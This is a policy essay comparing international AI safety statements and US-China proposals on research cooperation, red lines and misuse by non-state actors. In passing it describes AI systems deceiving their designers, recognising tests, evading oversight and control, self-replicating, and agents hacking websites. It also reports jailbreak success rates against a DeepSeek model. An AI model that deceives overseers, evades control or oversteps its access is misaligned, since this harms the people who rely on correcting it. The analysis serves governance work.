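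The second edition also includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It compares official guidance with developers' practices under ten principles. The first is that an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires. American, Chinese and Singaporean bodies all recommend such limits, and both OpenAI and DeepSeek run agents in isolated environments. The comparison relies heavily on published documents, so nobody had to reveal much. Bengio and colleagues call the findings exploratory and say there is less agreement here than in older areas of AI risk.

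Parties can also agree on a principle but plan to apply it quite differently. Another of the ten principles is that people should be able to trace what an agent did and on whose behalf. The Cyberspace Administration of China wants a central registration platform where anyone checking an agent can look up its developer, declared capabilities and certification. OpenAI's agent instead cryptographically signs its web requests so that the receiving site can confirm their origin. A standard that satisfies a website might not satisfy a regulator that wants a national register.

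### A different definition of mutual interest

Song and colleagues define areas of mutual interest as research and information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". Bengio and colleagues define them as things that developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating on". The second definition is based on what a developer could lose by working with others rather than what it gains by sharing.

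The new definition is closer to the approach of Bucknall and colleagues, who assessed only the risks of cooperation, but it fits some of the flags less well. Hardware checks could be extremely useful to two rivals with an agreement to keep, but Bucknall and colleagues rated some of the risks of joint work on verification as moderate. Such work therefore passes the 2025 test more easily than the 2026 one. Filters for abuse material pass the 2026 test more easily, because a developer gives up almost nothing by sharing them, but it may not gain much either if it already has a good filter.

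The 2026 Singapore Consensus also uses more confident wording. The 2025 version named areas for "potentially" beneficial cooperation, and the 2026 version omits "potentially". However, the 2026 introduction was not fully updated. It still places the areas for cooperation in sections 1 to 3, although two of the flags are in the new section 4, on society's resilience to AI failures and misuse. Some differences in wording may therefore not reflect decisions by the contributors.

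### Priorities without a flag

Interpretability is the most prominent subject that both editions list but neither flags for cooperation. Song and colleagues want methods that work on large models and find flaws better than simpler techniques do. A year later, Bengio and colleagues report that some developers use interpretability to test alignment and monitor models in operation, but they still doubt that it is broadly better than simpler methods. Neither edition explains why interpretability is not flagged, though capability spillover is an obvious possible reason.

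Bengio and colleagues come closer to stating such a reason for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that people could not reliably supervise alone. One method is to have a weaker but more trusted system monitor a stronger one. They warn that a developer could use the same methods to build systems more powerful than people can reliably monitor. This concern applies whoever does the research, but it would also make a government hesitate to help a rival with it.

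Attack methods have no flag either. Researchers use them to find inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. One public competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in commercial use. A shared collection of these attacks would help every developer fix its models, but it would help attackers just as much if it leaked.

Other gaps are harder to explain. Bengio and colleagues say that the largest obstacle to labelling AI-generated media is getting everyone to adopt the same standards. They flag agent protocols for nearly the same reason, but they don't flag media labels. They also don't flag secure evaluation infrastructure, which would ideally let an outside tester examine a model without access to its parameters, and without the developer learning exactly which tests the outsider ran. Rivals who distrust each other would seem to need this more than most. The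 note for policymakers lists it, along with shared thresholds and incident reporting, among the needs that recur in every area. Bengio and colleagues don't flag every example, so these gaps may be omissions.

Song and colleagues list resistance to distillation in 2025. Distillation means training one model to imitate another, usually a smaller model to imitate a larger one. It makes AI cheaper to run, but it also lets an outsider copy some of the abilities of a model whose parameters are secret. They propose access systems that detect such copying and ways of generating a model's answers that make them less useful for training a copy. They concede that existing techniques can't prevent large-scale distillation without making the model perform much worse.

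The main report of 2026 drops this priority without explanation. A company with a leading model would want the defence, but not a competitor hoping to catch up by copying that model. They might agree more readily on the other danger Song and colleagues mention, that an attacker can use a copy to prepare attacks on the original.

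## The statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The IDAIS scientists put policy first, unlike the Singapore texts, which leave it out. Their five short statements are mostly recommendations to governments and developers and mention research in passing. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, who founded the dialogues, signed all five. Many of the other signatories changed from one meeting to the next, so differences between the statements may reflect who attended as much as a change in anyone's views.

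### Oxford, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. Most of the 19 signatories were academics, and four worked at Chinese institutions.

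The signatories begin with misuse, because people could already easily bypass developers' safety filters and AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. Future systems might also escape human control, and even systems that do what their makers want could weaken existing institutions. The signatories think these risks together may threaten humanity's existence within decades.

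The statements call for governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including its open-source copies and derivatives. They also call for governments to monitor large data centres, track incidents and require independent audits. Under these proposals, operators must immediately shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with every copy. This requirement is hard to apply to open-weight models, because nobody can shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

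The signatories say developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety, and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit safety work in at least the same proportion. They don't explain why they chose a third. They ask researchers to align advanced systems with their designers' intent and with social norms, to make them withstand attacks and rare failures, and to keep people in control. They also want advances in safety "shared widely", and they make no exception for results that are dangerous or secret.

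### The Beijing red lines, March 2024

The Oxford group had called for red lines without saying what they should be, and the Beijing group proposed five. Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner, signed this time, as did the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. About half of the 24 people on IDAIS's list worked in China. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who also signed, said there was "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to the technology site Silicon UK.

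IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the five and describes the list as incomplete:

- Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too. Since the line requires both approval and assistance, a developer would cross it by approving the work and then leaving all of it to the AI. The signatories don't say how much assistance is enough, which matters to any company that uses AI to build its next model.
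- Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence. An agent that gave itself extra permissions to finish a task might qualify, but two governments could read the same log and disagree about what was undue.
- Help with weapons. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. A tester needs a baseline here, such as what the same person could do with a search engine. The signatories make no exception for governments, so a literal reading would cover a nuclear state's own weapons designers.
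- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Testers can try this out on a simulated network, although nobody has put a figure on "serious".
- Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines. Ordinary lying does not count. This line protects the other four, because a system that could hide its abilities would pass the tests for them.

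The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, even if the system never uses it. A developer might build a model that could attack a bank, then add safeguards to prevent the model from doing so. The signatories don't say whether "AI system" means the model alone or the model with its safeguards, so it is unclear whether this would cross the line.

The signatories want shared red lines because scientists and governments together helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. To enforce the lines, each country would register its most powerful models and training runs and align its rules with a global standard. International auditors would check whether it had done so, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets. That threat is weakest between the United States and China, which already restrict each other's technology companies for other reasons.

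The signatories want research to produce tests for each red line before any model comes close to it, including more automated evaluation and more red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Developers would have to prove that their models do not cross these lines, by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof. The group also proposed exchanges of visiting researchers and repeated the demand that a third of R&D spending go to safety.

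### Venice's three proposals, September 2024

The third meeting was about enforcing those lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, the non-profit that then housed the organisers. About 30 people signed the meeting's statement, including former Irish president Mary Robinson, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator.

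IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. The first is for emergency preparedness agreements, because catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities would write a global contingency plan. An international body would then press states to register models, disclose information about them, report incidents and agree on tripwires, which are warning signs that set off a planned response. This is probably the easiest proposal for a rival to accept, since a state can prepare for an accident without limiting what its companies build.

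Under the second proposal, a safety assurance framework, developers must demonstrate to their own government that their systems will not cross the red lines. The evidence required depends on whether a model has passed an early-warning threshold set short of each line. For the cyberattack line, the threshold might be the ability to find unknown flaws in widely used software. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing, but for a model above it, the developer must submit a "safety case", a full argument that the system is safe, before release. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and monitoring would continue after release. States could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before training continues.

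In the IDAIS text, a safety case is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Noema printed a weaker version, in which the developer must show a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable way. The stricter wording would be very hard to meet, because the signatories admit that the science needed to control such advanced systems does not exist yet. Taken literally, it would require a developer whose model had passed the threshold to wait for that science.

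The third proposal is a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for independent research on AI safety and on how to verify agreements. At first, the verification methods would let a state check what a developer says about its tests and safeguards. Later, they might let states check each other's declarations of large training runs, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into chips. The signatories want international teams to develop these methods and try to break them, so that every side trusts them. In the IDAIS text, the funds grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while in Noema's version they eventually reach a third of it.

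This proposal is the closest the five statements come to a plan for rivals to do research together. It accompanies a request that states treat AI safety as a cooperative field, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". The news site Futurism complained that the Venice group was vague about what the risks are and how they might come about. The group refers readers to the Beijing red lines for the dangers, but it says little about how a system would cross one.

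Zhang, a founder of the dialogues, said at the time that many governments, including China's, had used the statements when writing policy, but he did not name a specific policy.

### Shanghai's turn to deception, July 2025

The earlier statements had treated loss of control mainly as a future danger. In Shanghai the signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, whose chief executive was one of the signatories, identifies this sentence in its *Special Edition* (2025) as the main departure from the earlier statements. The Shanghai statement repeats much of their content.

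The 32 signatories on IDAIS's list include two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank. Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who advised Elon Musk's company xAI, also signed.

The new subjects were misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and deception, which can hide the misalignment from them. Deception is a serious problem for the Venice framework because a model that detects a test may behave well only until the test ends.

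The signatories still ask for more tests. They want developers to rigorously evaluate and red-team models, and to monitor them before and after release. According to the Chinese news portal NetEase, they also ask for third-party assessment, disclosure of risks and the ability to switch a model off at any time. Their second request is for red lines that states can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Their third is for research on "safe-by-design" systems, whose safety comes from the way they work rather than from safeguards added later.

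These red lines prohibit actions by an AI, whereas three of the Beijing lines prohibited abilities. Developers can more easily accept a rule about actions, because their models keep gaining dangerous abilities as a by-product of general progress. But such a rule is harder to verify, because tests can show that a model is able to break into a network but not that it never will, especially if the model can recognise a test.

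In 2023, the Oxford signatories asked for AI to be kept aligned and under human control. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* nevertheless presents the later Shanghai text as the first worldwide call for this.

### London's turn to attackers, April 2026

The London group wrote mainly about people who would use AI to attack others. They warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four founders among the signatories.

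AI's hacking ability was already in the news when the meeting took place. On 7 April Anthropic had restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Two days before the meeting, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI was becoming able to do hacking work that had required rare expertise.

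The text in Tsinghua AIR proposes legally binding cyber thresholds and staged access to dangerous models. Developers would give trusted defenders early access so that they could repair their systems before a wider release, and would then check the identity of users of the most capable models. In Beijing in 2024, the signatories wanted no system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, but the London group assumed that models with advanced attack capabilities existed and tried to manage access to them.

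They also want the leading AI countries to share signs of AI-enabled attacks with each other. The United States and China have a common interest in this because criminals threaten both, but governments also hack each other. A government that reports what it has detected also reveals what it can detect. The statement is about non-state actors and doesn't address this problem.

The evidence on biological risk is more mixed than the warnings suggest. The signatories say that AI now beats experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. They also say that by mid-2025 it could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, which is well short of making a weapon. For open-weight models, they recommend filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data and releasing the filters as open source. They call filtering a way to buy time. They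 also want every country with companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to make those companies screen orders.

Unlike the Oxford group, the London signatories say what to hold back. They write that only vetted users should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets, and that researchers working on biological defences should avoid inadvertently advancing the means of attack.

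The two language versions differ slightly on cooperation. In the English version, states should "commit to prevention efforts", which each state could do alone, while in the official Chinese translation they commit to working together. On evaluations, the English version calls for "domestic capacity" in leading countries, and the Chinese version uses a word that also suggests self-reliance. Neither version calls for rivals to test models jointly.

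### What stayed and what disappeared

With the research separated from the governance demands, the statements look like this:

| Meeting | Research areas | Governance demands |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | Alignment, robustness, human control | Registration, audits, shutdown at red lines, a third of R&D for safety |
| Beijing 2024 | Tests for red lines, automated evaluation, safety guarantees | Five red lines, registration, market access tied to an international audit, a third of R&D for safety |
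| Venice 2024 | Foundational safety research, agreement verification | International body, incident reporting, safety cases, research funds |
| Shanghai 2025 | Safe-by-design systems | Mandatory safety evaluations, verifiable red lines, international body |
| London 2026 | Cyber and biological evaluations, data filters, protection of open-weight models, defences | Legally binding cyber thresholds, access controls, sharing of threat information, screening of DNA orders |

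The research column overlaps a good deal with the Singapore priorities. The governance column, which has no counterpart there, contains most of what a government would object to. For example, an official could support every research area in the table but reject an international body with a say over access to markets.

All five groups wanted somebody to examine powerful models before release, and all worried about both misuse and loss of control. The London statement leaves out much else that had appeared in earlier statements, including red lines, registration of models, a fixed share of R&D for safety and any mention of a public good. It mentions loss of control once, near the end, as one of the risks still to come. It also refers to "societal-scale harm" rather than the existential risk described in the Oxford statement.

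The London text also leaves out agreement verification, although the Venice group had wanted to fund it on a large scale. The text mentions formal verification only as a way to make software more secure, which is system verification.

The organisers had chosen AI-enabled attacks as the theme, so these gaps don't show that the signatories gave up their earlier demands. The theme does suggest where the organisers thought governments might act. The US and Chinese governments both already want to stop terrorists and criminals, whereas the Beijing red lines would have restricted their leading companies.

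### Is AI safety a global public good?

The Oxford signatories called AI safety a "global public good", and the Venice group put the phrase in the title of its statement. Neither group defined the phrase. The Chinese version of the Oxford statement describes AI safety only as a common interest of the whole world, but the Chinese account of the Venice meeting, Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), uses the economists' term for a public good.

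A public good in that sense, such as a lighthouse, is something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one party can use without reducing another's use.

The Venice group argues that AI safety is a public good because the risks are global. Global risk is not enough to show this, since a pandemic is global too, but a dose of vaccine protects mainly the person who gets it. A stronger argument is that safety work prevents catastrophes. If Chinese researchers find a way to stop AI agents escaping control and developers adopt it, Americans are safer too, whether or not they paid for the research. Their safety takes nothing away from anyone else, and China could not withhold it from them.

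Each country therefore has a reason to let somebody else pay. Suppose the method would cost $10 billion to develop and would be worth $6 billion each to the United States, China and the European Union. None of them would develop it alone, although together they would gain $8 billion after costs. Rivalry makes this worse, because a country that spends on safety may fall behind the others. Joint funding removes the incentive to let others pay and reduces the risk of falling behind, and it requires no goodwill between the parties.

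The argument is even stronger if a single escaped system could harm everyone, because then everyone's safety depends on the most careless developer. The leading country could not protect itself by spending more at home, so it would gain by giving its safety methods to a rival that lacked them.

All of this is true of the outcome, a world without AI catastrophes. But rivals would share particular pieces of work, some of which fit the definition better than others.

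A published safety method fits the definition of a public good well. Any number of developers can use an open-source data filter without leaving less for others, and its creators cannot take it back. But it became a public good only when they published it, since they could have kept it secret. Calling such a method a public good is a reason to publish it, and the term doesn't describe methods that companies keep secret.

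A test result that names a weakness is different because its usefulness can depend on who else has read it. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can break into the software that runs hospitals. Any number of people can read the finding, so it seems to have the first property. But once attackers have read it, it is much less useful to the hospitals, because the attackers may strike before anyone has repaired the software. The danger is that no one can keep the attackers from reading it. London's early access for trusted defenders works only because it excludes other people. After the repair, the evaluator can publish the result so that everyone can learn from it.

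Computing power fails the definition for a simpler reason, since two teams cannot use the same chips at the same time. An alignment method that also improves AI capabilities can have both properties, yet a government might still refuse to share it. The definition covers who can benefit from a thing, but not whether one party's benefit is another's loss.

The phrase "public good" also has a second meaning in diplomacy. At the conference that followed the Shanghai meeting, China's premier, Li Qiang, said that AI itself should be an international public good. Concordia AI connects this with China's support for helping poorer countries develop AI. An American official could accept that safety research is a public good but reject the idea that advanced AI is one.

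*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong's article on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a narrower proposal that mostly avoids these difficulties. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere would work out together which abilities to test for, what evidence a developer should provide before release, and how outsiders can check that evidence without seeing a model's weights or trade secrets. The methods would be shared, while the models stayed private. The proposal leaves open who would see the result if a check found something dangerous.

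## US reports that put misuse by non-state actors first

Some American policy writers had chosen to start with attackers before the London scientists chose the same theme. These writers ask what two hostile governments could realistically discuss, and begin with non-state actors, meaning gangs, terrorist networks or lone individuals who act for no government.

The fullest version of the case comes from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which had met 14 times by June 2026, according to CISS, the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts it. In January 2026, Kyle Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* set out the problem for the dialogue, and one American and two Chinese members replied. Chan writes that anyone with a few hundred dollars can use a model that reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and programs better than almost any human. He expects malicious groups to use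 such models for cyberattacks, deepfakes, phishing, and biological and chemical weapons, and to choose targets, rehearse attacks and guide cheap drones. He is especially concerned about biological weapons because AI could help a beginner obtain the materials, make a pathogen and even spread it, steps that would otherwise be a major obstacle.

### Why begin there

Both countries are possible targets, and neither government wants such groups to have these abilities. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Hass and Chan add that working on this problem does not require "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese members who replied to Chan, agrees and wants the two countries to keep the most dangerous abilities away from third parties without restraining each other's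 AI development.

Each country also has a reason to care about attacks on the other. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two academics who argue that a cyberattack on China's factories could disrupt the world economy much as the COVID pandemic did.

The writers also think that specialists can discuss this risk without first settling any political argument. An experiment can test whether a model helps a novice make a toxin. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, likewise groups weapons, biosecurity and non-state actors as subjects that the two sides can discuss at a technical level and on which their interests generally align.

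Finally, they argue that neither side has to give up an advantage. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) want the two countries to discuss how to look for dangers but keep the details of what they find to themselves. A laboratory can explain how it organises a test of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons without sharing the questions.

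US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used similar language after the May summit, saying that the talks would seek best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. This is a harder goal than Chan's, because nobody can keep criminals from getting a model whose weights are already public. Chan assumes that criminals can already use powerful models, and he wants to limit what the models will do for them.

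### What the two sides would exchange

The first of Chan's three proposals is a common set of safety guidelines for releasing models, with limits on what a model will do for someone planning a cyber, chemical or biological attack. Without common limits, attackers can look for the least restrictive model in either country, a practice he calls "safety arbitrage". In the interview with Hass, he says the guidelines would not be binding.

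The second is to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI. In January Chan wanted this to include examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, likely aims and the individuals or groups that might be involved. By May he was asking for "categories of threat actors" instead of names. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at a Brookings event in October he suggested beginning with "selective sharing", including discussions of incidents that are already public. The proposal has become more modest each time, which probably makes it easier to accept but less useful for catching anyone.

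Chan's third proposal is an emergency hotline. If a group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other, officials would need a quick way to find out what had happened before anyone retaliated. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a similar channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a former diplomat, propose regular meetings between specialists from government agencies. Their initial list of risks covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems whose mistakes could damage critical infrastructure. The specialists would explain how they test for these risks before a model's release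 and how they try to reduce them.

Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander call this arrangement "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated when and how to announce a policy that each already favoured. The example is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an exchange of methods would persuade a government to take a precaution it had been resisting.

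Knight and Singer give the most detail on what the specialists would discuss. They would start with red teams, where the two countries could compare ways to set up the teams, to use other models in place of human attackers, and to look for dangers that appear only when a model can browse the web or run code. They also propose discussing "wet-lab proxy studies", in which people of differing skill carry out harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Comparing the results of people who have an AI assistant with those of people who have only published literature measures how much the assistant helps.

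Knight and Singer think rivals can discuss safeguards that sit outside the model, such as content filters and restrictions on use. Knight and Singer would exclude elicitation methods, methods that require access to a model's inner workings, and the exact biological or chemical knowledge that makes a model unsafe.

This conflicts with Chan's second proposal. Suppose a criminal group finds prompts that get a chatbot to write software for attacking hospitals. Under Chan's January proposal, one government might pass the prompts to the other, which could block them the next day. But prompts that draw out a dangerous ability are an elicitation method, so Knight and Singer would withhold them. They would instead explain how to organise a red team that could have found the weakness, which is safer to share but would do little to help a hospital already under attack.

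| Proposal | Risks to start with | What the sides would exchange | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, among others | Common guidelines, reports of misuse, calls in a crisis | Binding limits |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Cyberattacks, weapons, unreliable systems | Methods for testing models and reducing risks | Export controls, pressure on open models, access to US models |
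| Knight and Singer | Severe dangers that threaten both countries | Ways to organise tests, safeguards outside the model | Elicitation methods, dangerous knowledge, model internals |

Zheng doubts that cooperation between the United States and China is enough. The nuclear non-proliferation system worked partly because governments could control the necessary materials, whereas AI is cheap, easy to copy and already on sale everywhere. If American and Chinese models refuse to help an attacker, the attacker can look for a model from another country. Zheng would therefore take any understanding between the two countries to the United Nations. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, the American who replied to Chan, points out that computers and biological laboratories are much harder to spot than missile sites. He supports Chan's proposals but asks whether they will "really be enough".

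### What they keep out of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want separate talks on chip export controls. They reject any deal in which Washington would allow China better chips in return for restrictions on Chinese open-source models. They also don't want American officials to use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. Kimmel would likewise leave export controls to the economic channels that already deal with them.

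This rule responds to the failure of the first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024. In the American accounts, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent foreign policy officials, who wanted to talk about chips. Zheng instead attributes the failure to the two governments' different views of the threats and a later change in American politics. If he is right, better-matched delegations will solve only part of the problem. Removing chips from the agenda also removes what the Chinese side seems to have wanted most in Geneva, so fear of non-state attackers has to be enough to keep Beijing interested.

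Chinese access to the most advanced American models is also off the agenda. Anthropic gave 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, early access to its Mythos model to repair their software, and it turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help China defend itself, but they consider it politically impossible in Washington. This makes talks about common threats awkward, since criminals who got hold of such a model could use it against Chinese hospitals and banks that had no chance to prepare.

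They also don't want Washington to press China to give up open-source models, which nearly all Chinese developers release. Beijing would take such pressure as an attack on its AI industry, and the American government encourages open models at home.

Open models such as DeepSeek's cause the most concern about misuse by non-state actors. Knight and Singer cite American government research in which one DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard methods of getting around safeguards produced harmful answers from it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American systems. Shared guidelines could lead Chinese developers to release models with better safeguards, but users can remove safeguards from an open model. MacCarthy and Schonander propose cooperating to secure open models, which they call an unsolved technical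 problem. Until someone solves it, their agenda would do little to prevent misuse of open models, which are the easiest option for an attacker.

Qi Haotian, the other Chinese member who replied to Chan, has his own condition, which is that safety measures should target clearly defined dangerous uses and avoid broad limits on the spread of AI, because such limits could keep poorer countries behind. A filter for instructions on making nerve agents would presumably meet this condition, but restrictions on who may download a capable model probably would not.

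### How likely thirteen experts think progress is

Kimmel tested these ideas in the poll that ChinaTalk published in September 2026. Thirteen experts scored twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six worked on AI safety or Track II dialogues. Some of the topics came from the January 2025 report by Siddiqui and colleagues, and others from news coverage of the planned official dialogue.

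Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about its chances. The former officials scored only two of the twelve topics above 50 per cent for feasibility, which presumably means above the middle of the scale. These were nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent.

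Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that models could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The first three fit Chan's case well, and Kimmel recommends starting with them. But none of the three passed the halfway mark for feasibility among the people who had negotiated with China. Their high ranking must be due partly to their value or to the Track II group's optimism. The poll is therefore better evidence that misuse is worth discussing than that the discussion will succeed.

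The poll is also very small. It included only seven former officials, so if one of them changed a score from 2 to 4, the officials' average would rise by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and some referrals. The officials were all American, so their scores are American guesses about what Beijing would do.

Past disputes give the former officials reason for pessimism. China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. When the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart about a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the call, although the two countries had a telephone line for such emergencies. Kimmel warns that the same could happen to an AI hotline. He recommends a working group on one or two topics that would start with easy exchanges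 of information and become more ambitious over time.

### What the two countries' own documents have in common

The poll can't show what Chinese institutions think, but their documents give some idea. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, a conference paper with nearly the same title as the Oxford report from that January. The documents included laws, standards, government policies and company papers. The researchers collected them in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people.

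The researchers read the texts line by line and marked passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI, using categories adapted from Georgetown University. This gave them 241 Chinese and 189 American quotations. For each category, two of them separately judged how far the countries agreed, then settled differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap means most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" means partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" means the two sides mostly understood or emphasised the issue differently.

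| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, poor robustness, bias, lack of interpretability | Evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

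There was only moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, the category closest to Chan's concerns. Agreement was stronger on weapons, but China and the United States approached the problem differently. A test by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology classified hazardous chemicals as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. An American executive order focused on how much AI adds to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A model that refuses to provide a recipe would pass the Chinese test but might still help a determined chemist solve one problem at a time. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft but removed the reference from a later version.

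Even so, Siddiqui and colleagues put national security first in their recommendations. They want the two governments to discuss how to test models for dangerous abilities, with a subgroup on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. They argue for the subgroup partly by inference. Documents from both countries discuss protecting model weights from theft, so the researchers reason that both governments would worry about skilled hackers who work for neither.

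For reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, they recommend separate talks on technical standards, limited to ordinary product safety. Companies in both countries want to sell reliable AI abroad, so these talks might be easier to start with than talks on weapons, but they would do less about catastrophic risks.

The American half of the comparison is dated, because about 85 per cent of its quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order on AI that Trump has since rescinded. The researchers acknowledge this and add that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. They also did not measure how consistently different readers would mark the same text, so the line between moderate and weak overlap partly depends on judgement.

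### The risks this choice leaves out

Every threat on Chan's list begins with a person who wants to do harm. The list omits AI systems that escape their operators' control, as well as governments' own uses of AI, such as spying on each other and building autonomous weapons. The omission looks more serious after the incidents of 2026. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A guideline telling models to refuse terrorists would not have covered these intrusions.

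MacCarthy and Schonander can answer part of the objection because, besides misuse, their agenda includes unreliable systems, alignment, and ways to keep a model inside a safe environment. Knight and Singer also mention models that deceive their testers. These writers see non-state misuse as a good opening subject for talks that would cover other risks too.

Chan thinks neither government will currently accept binding limits on its own conduct that might leave it at a military disadvantage. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue covers state conduct in separate essays, including Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Qi defends starting small in general, because he thinks limited projects let the two sides build trust through practice, whereas beginning with an ambitious agreement would not. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing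 models until the two sides have restored some trust.

Starting small is reasonable for military AI, but Kimmel's examples suggest that one political crisis can end talks that took years to arrange. Starting small is also a weaker reason for postponing talks on loss of control. Neither government wants an AI agent loose in its power grid, and specialists can discuss how to contain one without revealing much that would help a rival. Guest and Williams proposed in 2024 that Track II participants share details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned system evade oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts tests for evading human control alongside tests for new pathogens. Nearly every argument for starting with misuse by terrorists therefore also applies to escaped AI agents.

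One remaining reason to put terrorists first is that Beijing may care more about them than about loss of control. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read, Chinese authors showed some concern about AI that copies itself or evades control, but American authors discussed it far more. Knight and Singer describe later signs of change. A Chinese government framework from September 2025 warns that AI could replicate itself beyond human control, and Shanghai AI Lab found signs of strategic deception in several of the 18 models it tested. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Xi told Trump their countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. None of this commits China to a joint test, but it weakens the case for postponing work on loss of control.

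Misuse by non-state actors is harder to separate from states' own conduct than Chan's list suggests. Qi notes that companies, researchers and individual developers often operate between state regulation and private use. A hacker may sell the same tool to a criminal gang and to an intelligence agency, and a government that uses such people has a reason not to report them. O'Hanlon thinks efforts against non-state actors will probably succeed only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another. That would make a supposedly easy subject for cooperation depend on one of the hardest. He ends by calling for a settlement between China and Taiwan.

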